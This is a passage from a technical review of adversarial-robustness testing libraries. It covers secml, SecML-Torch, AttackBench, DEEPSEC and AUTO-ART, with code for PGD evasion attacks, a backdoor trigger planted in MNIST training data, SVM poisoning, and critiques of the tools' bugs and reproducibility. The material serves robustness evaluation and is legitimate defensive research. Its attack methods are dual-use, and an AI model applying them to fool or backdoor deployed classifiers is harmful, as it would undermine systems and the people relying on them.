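The `dmax` parameter sets the budget, and `lb` and `ub` keep the features between 0 and 1 so that the attack can't succeed with impossible values. When `y_target` is `None`, any wrong class is accepted. After the run, the evaluator can plot the attack's path over a map of the loss to see whether it stalled or jumped back and forth. The map works for two features, but for images she has to plot the loss against the number of steps.

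The tutorial runs the attack with two optimisers, and both fool the classifier. Ordinary PGD uses 40 gradient evaluations, while PGD with a line search (the version in the code) uses only 7. A line search tries several step sizes along one gradient direction, so it replaces some gradient evaluations with loss evaluations. The tutorial prints only the gradient counts, so it doesn't show how many queries the line search saved in total.

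The last step repeats the attack on all the test points at budgets from 0 to 1:

```python
budgets = CArray.arange(start=0, stop=1.1, step=0.1)
evaluation = CSecEval(attack=attack, param_name='dmax',
                      param_values=budgets, save_adv_ds=True)
evaluation.run_sec_eval(test)
figure = CFigure()
figure.sp.plot_sec_eval(evaluation.sec_eval_data)
figure.show()
```

secml reruns the attack at each budget, so a curve that rises or levels off above zero would indicate a faulty attack. According to the tutorial, small changes are enough to evade this classifier.

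According to SecML's documentation, `CSecEval` stores the predictions, scores, losses and running times, but keeps the altered inputs only if the user sets `save_adv_ds` to true. The tutorial leaves this option off. The code above turns it on so that someone else can check that each altered input is within the budget and fools the classifier.

The tutorial's settings are not a model for a serious test. Its attack starts only once for each point, because `double_init=False` turns off the second starting point that secml uses by default. According to its comments, the solver settings should depend on the problem. The tutorial's own solver settings differ a lot from the defaults, with a PGD step size of 0.3 instead of 0.001.

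### A race car classified as a tiger

Melis and colleagues demonstrated secml on ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet, by making it classify a photograph of a race car as a tiger. They ran three attacks for 50 iterations each, adjusting the step sizes so that the attacks converged in that time. The code in SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)* gives the details:

| | CW | PGD | PGD-patch |
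|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | CleverHans | secml | secml |
| Values it may change | All 150,528 | All 150,528 | 4,200, around the licence plate |
| l2 size of the change | 1.87 | At most 1.87 | No effective limit |
| Step size | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Melis and colleagues ran CW without a budget. They fixed the balance between the size of the change and the loss, which led to a change of size 1.87, and then used 1.87 as the budget for PGD. They also set CW to aim for very high confidence, so 1.87 is not the smallest change that would fool the network. Spread evenly over the image, a change of this size would alter each value by a little more than one level out of 255.

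PGD-patch has a nominal l2 budget of 5,000, but changing all 4,200 values in the patch by the maximum of 1 gives an l2 size of only about 65. The only real limit is therefore the patch, which secml enforces by fixing the lower and upper bounds of every pixel outside it at that pixel's original value. secml's own PGD accepts only l1 and l2 budgets, but an evaluator can use per-pixel bounds in the same way to set an l-infinity budget for a single input.

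All three attacks succeeded. One plot shows the attack loss at each iteration, which shows whether an attack was still improving when it stopped. The other shows the network's confidence in "race car" and "tiger" at every point on the attack's path, so it would also show if the network classified the image as a tiger at some point but not at the end. Melis and colleagues found the plots particularly useful for choosing the step size and the number of iterations, and expected them to help others avoid common mistakes.

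The loss plot can also mislead, because secml rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1. An attack whose loss falls from 10 to 9.9 then looks like one whose loss falls from 10 to 0. Reading the two plots together helps tell these attacks apart, because confidence in "tiger" would hardly change in the first case.

secml can also explain a classification by highlighting the pixels or the training examples that influenced it most. For the patch attack, the most influential pixels were around the licence plate, which suggested that someone had tampered with that area. Explanations like this can show why an attack worked, but they do not measure robustness, and this one concerns a single photograph.

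### Poisoning a support vector machine

SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* uses the gradient attack on support vector machines described in the previous section. The training set has 100 points in two clusters, and the attacker adds 20 optimised points, a sixth of the enlarged set. Accuracy on 100 test points falls from 94% to 88%. Without a comparison with 20 randomly mislabelled points, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the optimisation.

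The tutorial also splits its data incorrectly. It sets aside 100 of its 300 points for testing, but then draws the training and validation sets from all 300 instead of the remaining 200, so either set can include test points. Both splits use the same random seed, so the validation and test sets may be identical. In that case, the attacker optimised her points on the same data used to measure the damage. secml does not check for such overlaps.

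### SecML-Torch

SecML-Torch works only with PyTorch models. It has its own versions of three evasion attacks: PGD and two minimum-norm attacks, DDN (decoupled direction and norm) and FMN (fast minimum-norm). DDN reduces the allowed distance after a step that fools the model and increases it after one that doesn't, so the search settles near the decision boundary. FMN works similarly and covers more distance measures. Users can run other evasion attacks through wrappers for Foolbox and Adversarial Library, a collection of attacks for PyTorch.

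A basic evaluation takes only a few lines:

```python
attack = PGD(epsilon=0.4, perturbation_model="l2",
             step_size=0.01, num_steps=100)
altered = attack(model, test_loader)
robust_accuracy = Accuracy()(model, altered)
```

Code this short does not check whether the attack worked properly, so the user has to. For example, with 30 steps instead of 100, this attack could not reach the edge of its budget, but the result would still appear as robust accuracy at 0.4.

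Several features address errors covered in earlier sections:

| Feature | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Trackers and logs, with plots in the program TensorBoard | Stopping an attack that is still improving |
| Ensembles that keep the worst attack for each input | Reporting only the best single attack |
| Replaceable losses | Using a loss whose gradient vanishes |
| Expectation over Transformation | Following one random draw of a random defence |
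| Wrapped versions of the same attack | Trusting one faulty implementation |

SecML-Torch offers PGD, FMN and DDN both in its own code and through wrappers around other libraries, so users can compare the versions. If two versions with the same settings give clearly different results, at least one of them needs investigation.

SecML-Torch also has its own tools for two poisoning attacks, backdoors and label flips. In its tutorial *Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker adds a white 4 × 4 pixel square to some of 10,000 MNIST training images and labels them as the digit 1. The text gives the share of altered images as 10%, but the code sets it to 20%. The trained network classifies 63.3% of clean test images correctly and labels 43% of the images with the square as a 1.

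The 43% overstates the effect of the square. The tutorial adds the square to all 1,000 test images, but 126 of them already show the digit 1, and a network that ignored the square would still classify most of these as a 1. If all 126 are among the 430 apparent successes, the backdoor worked on 304 of the other 874 images, or 35%. The clean accuracy is also suspiciously low, but the tutorial does not train a network on clean data for comparison.

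The tutorial's code uses the wrong dataset as the baseline for its label-flip experiment. The attacker swaps the labels of half the zeros and half the ones, and the tutorial compares the resulting network with one trained on "normal" data. These "normal" data are actually the backdoored images from the first experiment. This is why the attack appears to improve accuracy, from 72.4% with the "normal" data to 81.6% with the flipped labels.

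### Versions and upkeep

secml is old software with little recent development. SecML's release page gives the current version as 0.15.6, describes its status as alpha, and lists Python 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8. Python's own maintainers stopped supporting 3.8 in October 2024. The CleverHans wrapper needs a version of Python below 3.8 and version 1 of TensorFlow, so reproducing the race-car example means setting up outdated software.

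The last dated entry in SecML's *CHANGELOG* is for version 0.14.1, from April 2021. The only change listed for version 0.15 in SecML's *Releases* is the move to the code-hosting site GitHub. Development has not stopped completely, since Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded a change to the repository in June 2025. The index listed eight open issues, and the owners had not archived the project.

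SecML-Torch is more up to date than secml. Its developers packaged the current version, 1.4, with Python 3.13. The page for version 1.4 describes attack ensembles and Expectation over Transformation, which the page for version 1.3 did not mention. SecML-Torch is normally the better choice for an evaluator starting work on a PyTorch model. secml still has a broader range of features, with gradient attacks on scikit-learn classifiers, optimised poisoning, explanations, and support for sparse data (long feature lists that are mostly zeros, as in malware detection).

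Both libraries have had errors that could distort an evaluation. Until January 2020, secml's PGD did not always return the best point it had found. *Indicators of Attack Failure* later reported the same error in four other libraries. Until December 2019, secml's CleverHans wrapper reported the number of gradient evaluations as the number of classifier evaluations. In SecML-Torch, attacks built from replaceable parts did not pass the user's step size to the optimiser. The developers fixed this in version 1.2.2, according to Safety's *Secml-torch*. Before the fix, an evaluator could have tested several step sizes and seen no change in the result because the software ignored the setting.

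### The developers' comparison with other libraries

In their 2022 description of secml, Pintor and colleagues compare it with Foolbox, ART and CleverHans on eleven features, including support for scikit-learn, wrappers for other libraries, explanations and tutorials. They conclude that only secml offers both attack-loss plots and security evaluation curves.

The comparison comes from secml's own developers, who also chose the features to compare. Several of these, such as separating the loss from the optimiser, are central to secml's design, so a favourable result was likely. The table shows only whether each library offers a feature fully, partly or not at all, not how strong, correct or fast its attacks are. An evaluator can draw a security evaluation curve from any library's results with a few lines of code.

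The comparison is also out of date. The paper bases its descriptions of ART and CleverHans on reports from 2018, and ART has since reached version 1.20.1, according to the release list in Trusted-AI's *ART 1.15.1*. The comparison shows fairly well what secml's developers wanted to add in 2022, but it is a poor basis for choosing a library now.

### Decisions left to the user

With either library, the user has to choose the threat model. secml will draw a curve whether `dmax` is 0.4 or 4, but it cannot check whether a change of that size leaves the true class unchanged or whether a real attacker could make it. secml's attacks work on lists of features, so a user who needs working objects has to add the manipulations herself or use an extension such as secml-malware for Windows programs.

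The user also has to adapt the attack to the defence. For example, if a PyTorch model rounds its inputs, an ensemble of PGD, FMN and DDN fails because all three attacks rely on the gradient. The trackers would show a constant loss, but the user has to recognise the problem and add BPDA.

Settings are harder to judge because a poor choice often produces no obvious sign of a problem. Both libraries make it easy to repeat an attack with other settings and record the results, but the user has to decide when she has tried enough of them.

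## Differences between attack libraries and the reproducibility of results

Attacks with the same name can give very different results in different libraries. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure such differences. They used code published by the attacks' inventors and implementations from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, DeepRobust, ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) and AdvLib (Adversarial Library).

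This gave 102 implementations, counting an attack separately for each library and distance. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. They kept the default settings, except that they shortened most versions of the very slow Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack.

### Counting passes through the model

The number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's computation. One attack may need one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while another needs many more because it restarts or tunes its own settings. AttackBench therefore counts the passes for each image. It wraps the model in code that gives the attack the model's normal outputs and gradients and counts each request. It allows each attack up to 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 iterations with one forward and one backward pass each.

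The wrapper has to stop an attack without altering the attack's code. Once an image has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero for anything the attack submits. The attack keeps running without an error but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found up to that point.

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD doesn't minimize the change to the input, so AttackBench runs it at ten budgets. Under l-infinity, the first budget is 1/255. AttackBench doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until one budget has failed and another has succeeded, then runs a binary search between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each has about 200.

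### The optimality score

For every image, AttackBench takes the smallest change that any of the attacks found. Together these changes form the result of an imaginary best attack. The optimality score compares a real attack with this one, using the areas under their security evaluation curves:

score = (clean accuracy × range − tested area) / (clean accuracy × range − best area)

The range of budgets runs from zero to the point at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image. Clean accuracy times this range is the area if an attack found no adversarial examples. The score is therefore the tested attack's reduction in area as a share of the best attack's reduction.

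The ten images used earlier to draw a curve can serve as an example. The distances are in units of 1/255:

| Attack | Smallest change found for each image | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 | 4.3 |
| Tested | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12 | 6.0 |

Clean accuracy is 0.9 and the range is 12, which multiply to 10.8, so the score is (10.8 − 6.0) / (10.8 − 4.3) = 4.8 / 6.5, or about 0.74. AttackBench ranks attacks by their average score over all the models.

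The score depends on which other attacks are in the benchmark. If a new attack lowered the best distance for the ninth image from 8 to 3, the best area would be 3.8 and the tested attack's score would fall to 4.8 / 7.0 = 0.69, although its own results had not changed. The score also does not reflect failures at the end of the range. If the tested attack had never fooled the model on the tenth image, its area up to 12 would still be 6.0. AttackBench therefore also reports the success rate with no limit on the size of the change.

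An average over models can hide a very low score on one of them. AdvLib's version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, scored over 96% on four CIFAR-10 networks under l-infinity but 0.6% on the one with the k-winners-take-all defence. It fooled that network on 99.9% of the images, but with changes far larger than necessary.

### The same attack in different libraries

No attack averaged 100%, so even the best attacks missed some smaller changes that others found. The top attacks on CIFAR-10 were σ-zero under l0 (98.4%), PDPGD under l1 (93.2%), DDN under l2 (92.9%) and targeted APGD under l-infinity (97.6%). The high-ranking implementations usually came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the attacks' inventors. Two of AttackBench's authors also wrote AdvLib, and members of the team helped invent σ-zero and DDN, so it would be useful for researchers with no stake in the ranking to repeat the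 evaluation.

A library's overall reputation is a poor guide to its individual attacks. These are the scores, in per cent, on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Inventors' code | AdvLib | Foolbox | ART | Torchattacks | CleverHans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, l-infinity | – | – | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| PGD, l-infinity | – | 95.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | – |
| PGD, l2 | – | 29.4 | 86.4 | 93.3 | 94.9 | – |
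| FMN, l-infinity | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | – | – | – |
| FMN, l2 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 48.0 | – | – | – |

FGSM takes a single step, so implementations have little room to differ, and the four versions agree. Foolbox's FMN matches the original code under l-infinity but gets only half the score under l2. AdvLib's PGD does well under l-infinity but very badly under l2. An evaluator who had checked either attack only under l-infinity would have had no reason to expect the low l2 scores, which could come from the default settings or from mistakes in the code.

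Two programs can also use different numbers of backward passes to compute the same gradient. Many attacks need the gradient of the difference between two logits. Some versions of CW and FAB compute a gradient for each logit and subtract one from the other, which gives the same result but takes two backward passes instead of one, so the attack reaches the limit sooner. On the network in the table, ART's l2 version of CW averaged 476 forward and 1,523 backward passes and succeeded on 61.2% of the images. AdvLib's version needed about 800 of each and succeeded on 99.9%.

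Cinà and colleagues' introduction mentions five programming errors. Their results describe three crashes and a missing feature:

- The inventors' code for BB, the Brendel-Bethge attack, crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes if an image's label number equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's FMN crashes under l0 while projecting a point back into the allowed region.
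- Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different budget for each image in a batch.

Only the paper's detailed results show a failure that is more serious than a crash, because the user gets no warning. When Torchattacks' APGD attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network in batches, it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never searched for an adversarial example. Its recorded success rate of 5.2% counts only images that the network already misclassified. The same code had a success rate of 98.5% when run on one image at a time, about the same as the inventors' version.

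The failed run should have scored zero, since it did not reduce the area under the curve, but its score in the tables is 66%. Scores for attacks with low success rates are therefore unreliable.

### APGD in ART and in the original code

The largest gap that Cinà and colleagues discuss is between two implementations of APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10 under l1, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. They read ART's code and found that it starts the attack five times at each budget by default, while the original starts once. The extra starts use up passes, so the search reaches the limit before trying smaller budgets. For example, if each start took 200 passes, five starts would take 1,000, and the search would end after two of its ten budgets.

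If this explanation is right, the low score results from combining ART's default number of random starts with AttackBench's limit on passes, not from an error in ART's code. Using one start or raising the limit might remove most of the gap. Extra random starts help an attack escape local optima, and an evaluator with no limit on computation would often want them. The comparison would still be useful to anyone with limited computing time who runs ART with its default settings, but it would not show that ART's APGD is a worse attack when both versions have enough passes.

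Cinà and colleagues did not test this explanation by rerunning ART's version with one start, and some of their results don't fit it well. Under l1, ART's version used an average of 1,176 passes per image, fewer than the original's 1,530 and well below the limit, so the limit may have stopped the search on some images but not on all of them. ART has the same default under l-infinity, where it scored 77.5% against the original's 97.5%, a much smaller gap than under l1. The 90.9% also came from a version of APGD designed for l1, while the results list ART's attack simply as APGD. The two programs may therefore differ in more than the number of starts.

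On ImageNet the original code was the one that did badly:

| Distance | Original APGD | AdvLib's APGD |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 36.2% | 95.9% |
| l-infinity | 39.1% | 97.0% |

Cinà and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet gap comes from the default losses. The original code uses cross-entropy, and AdvLib uses the DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein's tests showed that the choice of loss can make this much difference. But the default losses also differ on CIFAR-10, where the two versions' l-infinity scores were within 7 points on every network. Running both versions with the same loss would show how much of the ImageNet gap it explains.

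*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the benchmark, advises practitioners to examine an attack's implementation carefully before relying on it. The APGD results suggest checking the default loss and number of starts first, which a user can do without reading the whole program.

### DEEPSEC and inherited errors

A benchmark can contain the errors it is supposed to detect. DEEPSEC, presented at a leading security conference in 2019, uniformly compared 16 attacks and 13 defences. That year, Carlini published *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, which argued that DEEPSEC's results were misleading. DEEPSEC's implementations of attacks and defences contained errors that made them look less effective than they were. It also tested the defences on adversarial examples computed for undefended models, so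 it simulated an attacker who was unaware of the defence.

Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC judged each defence by its average result over the attacks. Suppose 15 attacks leave a classifier's accuracy at 90% and the sixteenth reduces it to 0%. An attacker would use the sixteenth, so the average of about 84% overstates the classifier's security. Running every test on one platform made the comparison uniform but did not prevent such errors.

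Errors also spread when researchers build on each other's code. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, examined code for defending reinforcement-learning agents against attackers who slightly alter what the agents observe. These agents are programs that learn to choose actions by earning rewards. The code for SA-Reg, an early defence, contained an incorrect version of SGLD, a search method that adds random noise to gradient steps. The SA-ATLA code was based on SA-Reg's, and the WocaR-RL code on SA-ATLA's, and the error passed to all the later codebases.

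Comparing those codebases would not have exposed the error, because they all shared it. Andam and colleagues responded by writing a new library that keeps each method in a separate file. They also found differences between published methods and their code. For example, the WocaR-RL paper describes giving extra weight to critical situations, but its code does not do this.

### What an evaluation should publish

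Someone who wants to repeat an evaluation needs more than the paper and the name of the attack:

| What to publish | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The trained weights | Retraining can give a network with very different robustness, as happened with TRADES |
| The code for the model, the defence and the attack | The paper may omit a step or describe it incorrectly |
| The exact version of every library | Defaults and errors change between versions |
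| Every setting, including defaults | The same attack can succeed or fail depending on its settings |
| The random seeds | Starting points and random defences change from run to run |
| The result and altered input for each test input | Others can check each success and combine the results with those of new attacks |

A name such as "Foolbox PGD" could refer to code from any year since 2017. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) recommend identifying a tool by its exact release or commit (a saved version of the code). They also recommend recording the date of the run, the tool's known limitations and whether anyone was still maintaining it.

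The record should include the settings the evaluator tried and rejected. Andam and colleagues tested one attack with 432 combinations of settings on each of six defences. The strongest 5% of combinations against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. They point out that earlier studies tried relatively few combinations and often did not report which ones. A reader of such a study can't tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because nobody tried the right settings.

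Published results for individual inputs let readers calculate robust accuracy under the worst of several attacks on each input without rerunning the attacks. This figure can't be calculated from the published averages. AttackBench keeps results for each input, so its maintainers can add an attack and update every score without repeating old runs.

The evaluator must also identify the inputs exactly. "A random sample of 1,000 images" is not enough, and republishing the images may break their licence. For each image, AttackBench records a hash, a short code computed from the image's contents. Even a small change to an image changes its hash, so a researcher with her own copy of the dataset can check that she has the same images.

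The evaluator should save the altered inputs without rounding their values, so that others can check them even without the attack's code. Saving an input as an ordinary image file rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. This can change the value by up to half a level, which can be enough to undo a narrow misclassification.

### Different machines and batch sizes

Rerunning an evaluation from a complete record may still not give exactly the same numbers. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for attacking language models, warns that results can vary slightly between machines even with every seed fixed. It attributes this partly to batch size, the number of inputs a model processes together, which can cause small numerical differences.

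Such differences can arise because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a network performs millions of additions, and hardware and batch size can change their order.

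An attack can magnify a tiny numerical difference between two runs. If a gradient entry is very close to zero, a rounding error can reverse its sign and make l-infinity PGD move the pixel a full step in the opposite direction. The two runs then compute the next gradient at different points and may end with different results for that image.

With language models, batching can cause differences much larger than rounding would explain. The toolbox's developers compared answers that Llama 3.1 8B produced in batches with answers it produced one at a time. With the usual software, only 19% matched completely, and the developers' own batching function raised this to 71%. They also found that some models' input templates insert the current date, so the model receives a different input the next day. The toolbox therefore saves the complete input at every step of an attack.

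An evaluator can estimate these effects by rerunning part of the evaluation with another batch size and, if possible, on another machine. If robust accuracy varies only between 48.1% and 48.3% across these runs, a later result of 45% needs another explanation.

### Repeating a result does not make it right

A flawed attack can give the same wrong result every time. If a model rounds its inputs and therefore has a gradient of zero, ordinary PGD without a random start returns the original image on every machine. Anyone could repeat the result exactly from a published record of the evaluation, but the reported robust accuracy would still be wrong. The record is useful because it lets others find the mistake. Sabre's developers had released their code, so Carlini could break the defense by changing a few lines.

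To check a result, an evaluator needs a method that doesn't share the suspected error. Another implementation of the same attack may expose a coding mistake if its developers didn't copy the first one. But two correct implementations of PGD will fail in the same way on a model with a zero gradient, so the evaluator also needs an attack that works differently.

She can also try the attack on a model for which she already knows the smallest change that works. For the two-feature linear classifier in the first section, the smallest l2 change that reaches the boundary is 0.063. A minimum-norm attack that returns 0.13 has an error or unsuitable settings, and an attack that reports success with a change of 0.03 has an error, because no change that small can work. This test takes seconds and would detect an attack that never starts, like the one in Torchattacks, but not a loss that fails only on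 deep networks.

### Few tools are still maintained

Correcting an error in a library helps users only if someone releases the correction. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source tools for testing robustness and counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Only five were active: ART, SecML-Torch, secml-malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. The owners had archived one tool, and the other 22 were inactive. The sample includes most of the libraries in AttackBench but not AdvLib:

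| Tool | First change | Latest change | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2017 | 2025 | Active |
| SecML-Torch | 2023 | 2025 | Active |
| DeepRobust | 2019 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 2024 | Inactive |
| CleverHans | 2016 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Torchattacks | 2019 | 2023 | Inactive |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 2023 | Inactive |
| DEEPSEC | 2019 | 2019 | Inactive |

Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was maintained. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow, and CleverHans had the most stars of any tool in the study. Half of the tools became inactive within about three years of their first change, with a median of 40.6 months in the paper's main analysis and 34.7 in another passage.

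An inactive tool may still work. AutoAttack, for example, is still the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, and old results are easier to repeat when the code doesn't change. But old code may not run on a new version of PyTorch or Python, and errors that people find may go uncorrected. Under the 180-day rule, finished and abandoned tools both count as inactive, while a tool counts as active even if its only recent change corrected a spelling mistake. Active maintenance doesn't guarantee quick repairs. ART's developers took an average of 173 days to close a reported issue.

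An evaluator can reduce her dependence on the maintainers by saving the complete software environment with the results. This avoids the problem that Andam and colleagues describe in robust reinforcement learning, where existing code needs versions of the MuJoCo simulator that nobody maintains, and the saved agents load only with that code. The weights are public, but using them requires restoring the old software first.

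### Automating the whole evaluation

AUTO-ART, the framework Talluri published in 2026, automates more of the evaluation than the attack libraries do. It first checks for signs of gradient masking and estimates robustness without running an attack, then runs attacks under several distance measures and writes a report. It can also compare the results with thresholds and return a pass or a fail, so a software team could use it to block the release of a model that fails.

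The quick estimate compares the distances between classes with the spread within each class in the network's internal representation. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, Talluri found that it ranked them much as AutoAttack did and took about one-thirtieth of the time. He set its thresholds using the same ten models, so it is uncertain whether they work for other models.

AUTO-ART's main test for gradient masking is less convincing. It averages the size of the gradient with respect to the input and gives a warning if the average is above 0.1. Many models that mask their gradients have gradients of zero, so they would pass. A large gradient may only mean that small changes to the input have a large effect, as one would expect of a model that is easy to attack. The test flagged the two least robust of the ten models.

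Besides running this test, AUTO-ART compares white-box with black-box attacks and checks whether noise changes the gradient. It warns the user if at least two of the three tests are positive. A model with a gradient of zero passes the noise check as well, since noise leaves the gradient at zero. At most one test, the comparison of attacks, would then be positive, so AUTO-ART would give no warning.

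The paper's abstract and detailed results define the screening's 92% success rate differently. In the detailed results, it is the share of 12 known cases of masking that the screening detected, which would be 11 of 12. Talluri also chose the threshold for the gradient test using known cases of masking, so the figure is probably too optimistic for new models.

A pass from AUTO-ART also depends on the strength of its attacks. Talluri's experiments used only EAD under l1, and CW and DeepFool under l2. In AttackBench, ART's version of EAD averaged 53.3% on CIFAR-10, far below PDPGD's 93.2%, and DeepFool was among the worst l2 attacks. A model could pass an automated test with these attacks and fail against stronger ones from another library.
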